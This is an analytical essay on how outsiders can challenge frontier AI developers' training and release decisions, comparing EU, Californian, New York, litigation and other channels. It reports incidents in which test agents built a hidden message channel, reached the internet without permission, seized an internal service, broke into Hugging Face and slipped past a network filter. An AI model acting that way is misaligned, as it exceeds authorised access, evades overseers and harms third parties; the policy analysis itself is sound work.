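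The developer can then let its own staff and software use the model, give access to selected customers or testers, and release it to the public. It may also publish the weights, so that others can run and modify the model on their own computers. Some developers never publish the weights, while others do so on the day of release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want companies to record the earlier ones that made release inevitable, such as which training environments staff filtered, which tests they ran and which incidents they classed as minor. Each record would show who decided, who objected beforehand and whether the company could still stop. This adapts the decision record that would help the driver, which covers a decision that has already affected someone. A developer would have to write its record before it acts, while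 an objection can still change the outcome.

The best time for a challenge depends on what the challenger needs. While the developer is choosing data, changes are cheap, but nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. Just before release, test results are available, but the company has already spent the money and customers are waiting. It would therefore make more sense to let people object at several stages instead of only once, and to reopen an earlier decision when tests reveal something new.

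### From late May to 21 July

The Hugging Face incident shows how long important information can stay inside a company. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message channel and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and to the message channel, and advised that the test could continue.

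On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the message channel or understand what it meant, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its team first saw something wrong. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before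 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

A right to contest the decision of 27 June would have been useless to outsiders, because none of them knew that OpenAI had made it. If the law had allowed 30 days from the decision to object, the deadline would have passed on 27 July, six days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible and a month before the full report. For decisions like this, the time limit would have to start when the developer discloses what it did, and the law would have to require that disclosure.

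Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the days of the attack but not the warnings of May, June and 5 July or the advice to let the test continue. The public relies on OpenAI's own account for those.

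A review may also have very little time. The break-in started four days after the tests restarted. A tribunal that takes a month, which is quick for a benefit appeal, could have judged OpenAI afterwards but could not have prevented the harm. A standstill would have prevented it only if already in force.

Slow reviews can also fall behind when there is no emergency. If a developer finishes a new version every four weeks and one outside team needs six weeks to check each, after a year the developer will have produced 13 versions and the team will have checked eight. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish how long they take to build each version and how long anyone takes to check it, so that outsiders can see the gap grow.

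### Internal use

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If people could object only to public releases, no one could have challenged this model while it broke into another company's systems.

Letting people contest internal use as well is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI ran the tests to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release, and it switched some safeguards off to measure the models' real abilities. If anyone could delay such a test, a developer might test less and learn about a danger only after release. A forum would also have trouble identifying the decision to review, since staff may start using a model informally, with no announcement or launch date.

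A narrower rule could depend on what the model can do and what it can reach. A prototype that summarises documents on an isolated computer affects almost nobody outside the company. One that is good at breaking into computers and runs on a network with a path to the internet can affect strangers much as a released product can. But outsiders could not apply this rule on their own, because the developer is usually the first to know which kind of prototype it has.

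### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights limits what a later challenge can achieve. Once other people have copied them, the developer can't withdraw the model, repair every copy or see who is using it and for what. A court could still award damages, but if it sent the release decision back to the company, the new decision could apply only to later models. Anyone who wants to stop the publication of weights must therefore act beforehand, when the evidence is mostly forecasts. People who later modify the model may also cause harm that the developer did not foresee, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

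A company that wrongly withholds its model's weights can publish them a month later, but one that wrongly publishes them cannot take them back. This supports a review before publication, but not every objection is a good one, because delay also harms people. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face stopped the July attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model. A successful challenge to that model's release would have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it needed. People who would benefit from publication should also be able to speak at a hearing about open weights, much as drivers with high ratings might oppose a union that claims to represent all drivers.

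### Should developers decide alone?

The argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know the most. In Wang's account, they often understand better than anyone downstream how they test a model, how its abilities grow with scale and which results indicate catastrophic risk. They are also the first to see a danger and can act before the technology spreads. An outside body would have to learn all this from the company it was judging, and could easily block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

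Wang finds this convincing on whether a highly capable model should be released, but not on how customers then use it. A developer that controlled a hospital's or bank's use of its model would have "authority without consequence", because the customer bears the result. The same objection applies to training and testing when outsiders bear the consequences. OpenAI decided to resume its tests on 7 July, and Hugging Face began to suffer the consequences four days later.

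The incident also weakens the claim about knowledge. OpenAI had information that no outsider had, but one team held part of it in May, other staff had more in June, and the leaders who needed it in July did not have it. Superior knowledge is a good reason for a developer to make the first decision and explain it, but a weaker reason for nobody else to question that decision, since an outside question might have forced the company to combine this information.

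In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Anderljung, Smith and colleagues argued that developers should not be alone in making decisions about training, deploying and using frontier language models, because those decisions have far-reaching effects on society. Users, civil society and policymakers need trustworthy information to influence these decisions, and the paper proposed providing it through "external scrutiny", meaning audits, access for outside researchers, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

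"Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs" lists six requirements for scrutiny to work. Scrutineers need access to the system, an attitude of looking for problems, independence from the developer, resources, and expertise, and the amount of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. By these requirements, the METR and Redwood investigation was strong on expertise but weaker on independence, because OpenAI set its dates.

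The 2023 proposal does not provide full contestability, because scrutiny informs the public and the developer but gives an affected person no right to an answer. In Bovens's terms, it provides information and some questioning, but judgement and consequences depend on whoever reads the results.

Since then, outsiders have gained more access than authority. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to employees', and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with that access in May might have learned what the OpenAI team had seen and raised questions about it weeks before the break-in. Also in September, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and gave the public six weeks to comment. Yet at most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can still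 "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Evaluators' access also depends on the company's agreement, and neither that access nor a public comment period lets an outsider harmed by a model start a review.

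## Which ways of challenging a frontier developer exist now?

There are different channels for a company whose data an escaped AI agent took, a novelist whose book a developer copied, an engineer who distrusts a safety test, and a citizen who fears the next model. The citizen has the fewest options. Five questions help to compare the channels: who may use them, what the developer must disclose, whether it must answer, whether anyone can halt the decision while the challenge is pending, and who enforces the outcome.

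### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires all companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. According to guidance from the European Commission, these providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so it may hear of a model long before its release.

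Article 85 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets any person or organisation complain about a breach. But only the European Commission can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and its *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of the chapter's main duties, Articles 53 to 55. The tool covers AI systems, such as chatbots, for which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, is responsible. A user could complain about a chatbot but not about how its developer assessed the risks of the underlying model. Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account, so even someone whose complaint is admissible has no right to a decision.

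Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, have a right to complain about the model's developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to identify themselves, show that they qualify and give reasons. It accepts complaints only about developers that have placed the model on the EU market. For example, a firm that builds hospital software on a model could complain that the developer withheld documentation, but Hugging Face could not use this channel merely because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems.

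The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives complainants limited procedural rights. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream complaint and then wants to drop them, it must first let the complainant express a view, but that rule does not require it to open proceedings. The driver from the earlier sections is better off, because a GDPR complainant can take a data protection authority to court for rejecting the complaint.

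Another route is the Act's scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 in their personal capacity. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission may, but need not, then use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, under the European Commission's *Article 91*. A critic with good evidence could take it to a panel member, though the panel does not have to reply.

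### What the Commission can demand and stop

The Commission can demand much more from a developer than the public can. Its requests for information must state a purpose and deadline, and it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading reply. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are not enough to assess compliance. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the same access that employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

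OpenAI set the dates for METR and Redwood Research's investigation, but the Commission would set the scope of its own evaluation. The Commission must also consider whether a proposed expert has had a contract with the developer or any other provider in the previous 12 months.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the AI Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine brings the request close to a command, though the request must serve the Act's purposes and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

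In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only prima facie evidence of a breach, so it does not have to wait for an accident, which partly resolves the difficulty about forecasts. But it must still identify a breach of the Act, so outsiders who think the Act's standards are too low cannot use this power to challenge them. Outsiders also have no right to demand an order. And the measure the regulation names concerns the market, while a dangerous model may cause harm inside the company's own test environment.

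Developers have stronger procedural rights than the people their models affect. After receiving preliminary findings, a developer has at least 21 days to respond and can see documents in the file. These protections are reasonable for a company facing a large fine, but the regulation gives no comparable access to an injured third party.

### The first test of those powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

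The Office then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since; the panel contributed questions.

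ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents but the Commission had still learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Even with a duty to report, a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

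Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, four months after OpenAI's public disclosure, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. No developer had been fined over the incidents by then.

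Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption applies to the tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they start to apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support because it mentions systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

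As the official reads the Act, the Commission can take action after an escape, but nobody can use the Act to challenge the test that leads to one. As the lawyers read it, the prototype that attacked Hugging Face may never have come under the Act, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The courts may settle this question if the Commission opens proceedings, but that could take years.

People outside the companies have a small place in this process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. The AI Office briefs the forum on enforcement, which is useful for a campaign group but does not give it legal standing.

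### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the worry that a developer can quietly rewrite its own standard.

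When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a way for people to contact the company. The law doesn't require the company to reply, so it could leave even a careful objection to the release unanswered.

SB 53 also covers models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries, but they give the state some information about models that are never released.

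Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and members of the public can report one too. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and stolen weights or loss of control of a model if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether it counted would probably depend on the deception category and on what OpenAI's test was designed to provoke.

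Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which reach $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state delay a release or let an injured company sue for a breach of the developer's framework. A developer that ignored its own published safety test could therefore face a penalty, but a customer or neighbour who noticed could only report it to the attorney general.

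New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could use it yet in December 2026. It resembles California's law and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments brought the text closer to California's and removed that ban. Only the state could have enforced the ban, but critics of a release could have cited it as a standard that the developer had not set for itself.

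Two other California bills concern the people who check AI companies. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That version could have led to better-tested models but weakened injured people's lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The reporting channel would be useful only if the developer had hired an auditor.

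### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a power over OpenAI that neither state's general law provides. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a stated mission against its shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control. The two attorneys general could have gone to court to oppose the change, but they agreed to conditions instead.

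On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

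These conditions are clearer than the state laws on halting a release, because they identify a body that can do it. But that committee belongs to the organisation that controls the company. Its independence depends on its members, and outsiders have no right to put a case to it. A member of the public can write to an attorney general, who decides whether to act. The arrangement applies only to OpenAI, because its history as a charity gave the two officials leverage that they lack over a developer founded as an ordinary company.

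### Going to court

A lawsuit demands more of a developer than any other kind of challenge. The developer must respond to the complaint or risk losing by default, and it may have to hand over internal documents. The claimant usually needs to show an injury and a recognised legal wrong, so courts do little for people worried about a future model.

Some lawsuits do challenge a release decision after the fact. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to release it ahead of a rival. A court hearing such a case can consider whether the company took reasonable care over the release, which no individual appeal procedure would do.

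*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows what a successful lawsuit can achieve. Three authors sued in August 2024 over books that Anthropic had copied. The company had bought and scanned some and downloaded millions of others from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception to American copyright law, covered training a model on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a library of pirated copies.

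The judge then allowed the authors to represent a class, which increased the damages the company could face. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 works that the eventual settlement covered, the total would have been between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before legal costs, and to destroy the pirated files.

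The authors did well on the five questions. They had standing, the lawsuit exposed how Anthropic had collected its data, the company had to answer, and a court could enforce the result. But the lawsuit did not halt anything, and Anthropic kept the models it had trained. The authors successfully contested how Anthropic acquired its data but lost on whether it could train, and on Alsup's reasoning it could have trained the same models lawfully by buying the books. The class also left out authors who had not registered their copyright in time, so many people whose books Anthropic had copied received nothing.

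A data centre needs planning and environmental permits, which gives neighbours a way to object that most decisions about models don't offer. In Memphis, residents and environmental groups objected to the gas turbines that power a data centre where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. After a public hearing, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. By then xAI had been running turbines there for about a year on the basis that temporary ones needed no permit. The department had to decide in public, but its decision covered the air pollution and not the model.

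Disputes over data centers can block a site, as in Peculiar, Missouri, and can delay training because developers need somewhere to house their computing hardware. But someone worried about a dangerous model would have to argue about noise or emissions, and the developer might build elsewhere.

### Comment, evaluation and a White House pledge

Developers have opened some channels of their own. Microsoft AI invited comments on its draft code of conduct. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the draft's four constraints are that models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. OpenAI takes comments on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In 2025 it compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of it.

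Anyone can comment through these channels without proving harm. They cover only the rules for a model's behaviour, so a comment saying "do not train this model" would be outside their scope. The company also decides whether to reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. For public comment, a company would count the objections and list the ones that changed the text, so that people could tell whether commenting was worth their time.

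Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who would see much more than a commenter does. But the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement. Outsiders have no right to ask an evaluator to investigate a particular concern, and proposals differ on whether evaluators should be able to stop a decision.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could drop out without breaking the law. An auditor could make it harder for a company to deceive its own board, but the accord gives affected people no way to bring a complaint.

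### Employees

Employees are often the only people who know about a bad decision in time to contest it. Some speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Employees have also signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. An employer may find such a letter harder to dismiss than one from strangers, but like the 2023 pause letter, it creates no duty to answer.

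The law protects some employees who report a danger instead of publishing it. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for people with a professional connection to an AI company. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors on the reports at least quarterly.

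That internal channel is one of the few places where a developer must reply to someone who objects. But this part of the law does not cover employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, although California's general whistleblower rules may help them. Employees also have to recognise the danger. The OpenAI staff who noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 did not understand what it meant until July, so stronger protection might not have led them to report it.

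### Who decided the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by scored practice) that prepared its latest models for release for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

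OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

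In each case the company made the decision and also decided when it had done enough. These pauses are evidence that developers can act faster than a regulator. OpenAI stopped the September run within days, whereas the AI Office was still collecting answers about the July break-in in late November. But resuming tests shortly before that break-in was also a company decision. An outsider who thought OpenAI was restarting too early in August had no procedure for objecting and getting an answer.

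An outsider could more easily have blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra than required the training pauses. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is at least partly separate from the company's management, could have halted the release. The Commission could have kept the model off the EU market if it had found a prima facie breach. Article 93 also lets the Commission, after an evaluation, request measures to reduce a serious risk, and a judge can issue an injunction to someone who proves a likely legal wrong. But neither route gives a worried outsider a direct way to stop a training run, and the research exemption may block the Commission's route before a model reaches the market.

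The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the developer must disclose | Must it answer? | Can anyone halt the decision? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Downstream providers may complain; the scientific panel may send alerts | Training-data summary to the public; documents, incidents and model access to the Commission | Yes, to the Commission | The Commission can keep a model off the market or seek its withdrawal; its reach over testing is disputed | The Commission, with review by the Court of Justice |
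| California's SB 53 | Anyone may report an incident; only the attorney general may sue for penalties | Risk framework and release reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Not to the public | No | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | To the state | No | The attorney general |
| Conditions on OpenAI | The two attorneys general | Notice of significant governance changes | To the attorneys general | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The attorneys general |
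| Lawsuits over harm or copyright | People with an injury and a legal claim | Relevant documents, by court order | Yes | An injunction is possible | Courts |
| Data-centre permits | Usually residents and local groups | Land use, emissions and similar matters | To the permitting authority | Yes, for the site or its equipment | Local authorities and courts |
| Public comment on model rules | Anyone | The draft or current rules | No | No | Nobody |
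| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators the company accepts | Whatever employees can see, as pledged | As agreed | No general power | The company, or a contract if there is one |
| White House accord | Nobody outside the arrangement | Information for the auditor | Not to the public | No | Nobody, by law |
| Whistleblower channels | Employees and, in the EU, others with a professional connection | Nothing to the public | Large developers must update those who use California's internal channel | No direct power | Regulators and courts |

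## Can outsiders stop a developer's decision without taking command of it?

In December 2026, outsiders can complain about a frontier developer in several ways, but very few of them can hold up its plans. If nobody can ever stop a training run or a release, the developer can listen to every objection and carry on. For a challenge to be more than a complaint, an outside body must be able to stop decisions. But a body that can stop any decision on any ground can also set conditions for its consent. The developer must then meet those conditions or build nothing, so the body directs the developer without ever issuing an order.

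If this argument is right, people who want to hold developers accountable must choose between a body that only collects complaints and one that controls the industry. The doubtful part is the phrase "any decision on any ground". A body with narrower powers might do more than collect complaints without controlling the industry. But it would be of little use if its powers tended to grow until it took control, or shrink until it only collected complaints.

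### What a delay is worth

Suppose a review panel cannot forbid a release but can postpone it by a month, which would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. The panel wants the developer to drop a feature. If dropping it would cost $30 million and the panel hints that it will otherwise delay the release, the developer will probably drop the feature. If dropping it would cost $80 million, the developer will accept the delay. So the panel can extract concessions that cost the developer up to as much as the delay would, even if the law gives it no power to order them.

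The panel's leverage grows if it can postpone the same release repeatedly. Five postponements give it $250 million of leverage, and unlimited postponements amount to a veto. If a delay costs the developer nothing, the panel has no leverage, and the developer has little reason to answer the panel carefully.

The difference between complaint and command is therefore partly one of degree, and depends on how much a refusal harms the developer. It also depends on the grounds on which the panel may refuse. If the panel may impose its month's postponement only when the developer has skipped a legally required test, and the developer can get a wrongful postponement overturned quickly, then the panel's hint about the feature is a bluff.

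### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two roles that citizens play in a democracy. As authors, they act together, mainly through elections, to put forward laws and policies. As editors, they challenge particular decisions, individually or in groups, in courts, in the media or on the streets. Elections reduce the risk that a government overlooks policies the public has reason to want, and challenges help to remove policies that serve only a faction.

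An editor can control what a newspaper publishes without rewriting anything. Editors sometimes reject or amend an article, which Pettit calls interventional control. Writers who anticipate the editor's reaction and censor themselves give the editor inhibitory control. An editor who could have stopped an article but let it run has virtual control, and shares responsibility for the article with the writer. By the same reasoning, a panel with the power to stop releases would influence every release even if it had never stopped one, and would share the blame for a bad release.

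Pettit allows editors to influence authors, but requires that the influence work through reasons. A challenger argues that a decision lacks support from considerations the whole community accepts as relevant, and an impartial forum judges the argument. How the influence works is a better test of command than how much of it there is. A developer is responding to a reason if it adds a safety test because a forum might find its testing inadequate under a known standard. But if it drops a product because the panel's chair dislikes it, it is responding to someone's will. In the republican tradition to which Pettit belongs, being subject to another's unchecked will makes people unfree even if that person is kind.

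The newspaper comparison is weaker than the test Pettit draws from it. A real editor can reject an article as a matter of taste and can write the house rules. Pettit concedes that editors who negotiate over changes often come to look like co-authors, but thinks people can still tell editors and authors apart. That is true of a newspaper, where the author's name appears above the article, but less obvious for a panel that reviews every new model from the same few companies and talks to their engineers every week.

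In Pettit's scheme, the author of the decisions people contest is also a government they elected, but nobody elected a frontier developer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws a warning from Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It argues that such procedures can make a company's use of power more acceptable to the public but do not justify its having that power. A panel for model releases would face the same problem. The public can take the author's role only by passing laws, for example on which risks no company may impose on others, and a panel could then apply those laws.

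Pettit names three preconditions for contesting decisions by argument: reasons that people accept in common, openness about what the decision-maker is doing and why, and enough trust in the forum. Frontier developers most obviously lack openness, since they hold nearly all the evidence. People share reasons for settling some disputes but not others. Almost everyone agrees that a company's test agents should not break into strangers' computers. People disagree much more about how much risk of disaster would be worth taking for faster medical research, and a panel asked to settle that would have to rely almost entirely on its own preferences.

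### Many checks or one

Braithwaite (1997), an Australian scholar of regulation, argued that the separation of powers is one of the most central ideas in the design of institutions, but that theorists had applied it almost entirely to the state. They saw the threat to freedom in an autocrat who controls a government, and divided government into branches. Braithwaite extended the idea to the separation of powers within businesses. Cohen and Suzor's proposal for many partly independent bodies in and around AI companies has a similar aim. If different people investigate, judge and punish a developer, none of them can dictate terms alone.

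In *A republican dispersion of powers*, an essay in Braithwaite's honour, Pettit (2020) praises Braithwaite's contribution to this idea but warns against taking it too far. When many bodies must each consent, each can demand something in return. Supporters of a bill in the US Congress add clauses to win votes until the law may no longer fit with other laws, or nothing passes and everybody can blame somebody else. Pettit prefers the Australian parliament. He describes it as one author with many editors, since one party or coalition writes the laws and many others, mostly outside parliament, challenge them.

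Suppose five bodies can each veto a release, and each vetoes a dangerous release half of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop 97% of dangerous releases, against 50% for a single body, but they would also block 41% of safe ones, against 10%. Real bodies would rely on much the same evidence from the developer and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in safety would be smaller.

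One way to combine the two ideas is to let many people bring challenges but only one forum impose a delay. Evaluators, unions and regulators could all look for faults, and the developer would not have to win the consent of each. But the forum would hold all the power to delay, so the limits on that power would determine whether it reviews the developer's decisions or directs them.

### Acting only on a challenge

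A court hears only the cases that people bring to it. If a forum for training and release decisions had the same limit, it could not go through a company's plans and pick out whatever it disliked.

Outsiders often don't know what to challenge. No outsider knew, for example, that OpenAI staff had advised in June that the cybersecurity test could continue, so a forum that waited for a complaint would have done nothing.

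Evaluators with the same access as employees could solve part of this problem if they could challenge decisions but not rule on the challenges. They would see decisions that the public cannot, and the forum could halt a decision only after someone else had challenged it. Outsiders would still need their own right to file, because evaluators may be too busy or too close to the company. A forum might also encourage a friendly group to file an objection it wanted to hear. No rule about who starts a case can wholly prevent that, so the forum also needs limits on what it may object to.

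### A list of grounds

The law could list the grounds on which the forum may hold up a decision. These might include skipping a test that the law or the developer's own policy requires, ignoring a documented warning, and understating a risk that the developer's own results reveal. Suppose a developer could release a model in ten ways, and three of them fall under a listed ground. The developer can still choose freely among the other seven. If the forum could refuse for any reason, it could refuse nine and so choose the tenth for the developer.

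The list has to be precise to have this effect. If it included "unacceptable risk," a forum for AI models would have as much discretion as the undefined phrase "health and safety" gave Idaho's budget manager.

But a precise list will miss something. Before the summer of 2026, few people would have thought to list test agents that build their own message channel. A forum that could act only on listed grounds could not respond to an unlisted danger. If the law adds an emergency power for such cases, the forum may come to treat every awkward case as an emergency.

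Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body can extend. An unlisted danger would then justify a few days' delay, and anyone who wanted a longer one would have to persuade people who had not ordered the stop. The forum would need to act within hours, because a test can lead to harm within days, as OpenAI's did in July. The arrangement would fail if the second body routinely extended every stop, but a published record of its rulings would reveal that.

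### Reasons, delay and reconsideration

The forum could also have only a few remedies. It could require the developer to give reasons, pause the release for a fixed time while the forum considers them, and send the decision back to the developer to reconsider. It could not replace the decision with its own or forbid the release permanently.

Sceptics will reply that enforcement needs coercion. A developer could refuse to give reasons, or release the model during the standstill, unless someone can fine it or take it to court. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract binds least when it matters most, because a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Sceptics will add that once the state backs the forum with heavy penalties, the forum has the same power as a commander.

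The law can compel an answer without dictating it. A court can punish a witness for failing to appear, but it does not tell the witness what to say. Similarly, the law could fine a developer for releasing a model during a standstill and still let the developer decide what to do once the standstill ends.

Braithwaite, writing on why companies obey regulations, argues that regulators can rely most on persuasion when they have a severe penalty and a range of lesser ones available. That favours keeping strong penalties in reserve, but a developer that fears the largest penalty may give way to a hint with no legal basis. The heavy penalties should therefore apply to evading the procedure, not to disagreeing with the forum about the model.

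A more serious drawback is that a developer could give its reasons, wait out the standstill and then do something dangerous anyway. That may be tolerable if the developer can later withdraw the model from its own servers, but it is much harder to accept if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can undo that. For such cases, the legislature could ban specific kinds of release, and a court could enforce the ban. The decision to refuse a release would then rest on a law that applies to every developer rather than on a panel's view of one product.

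### The developer writes its own correction

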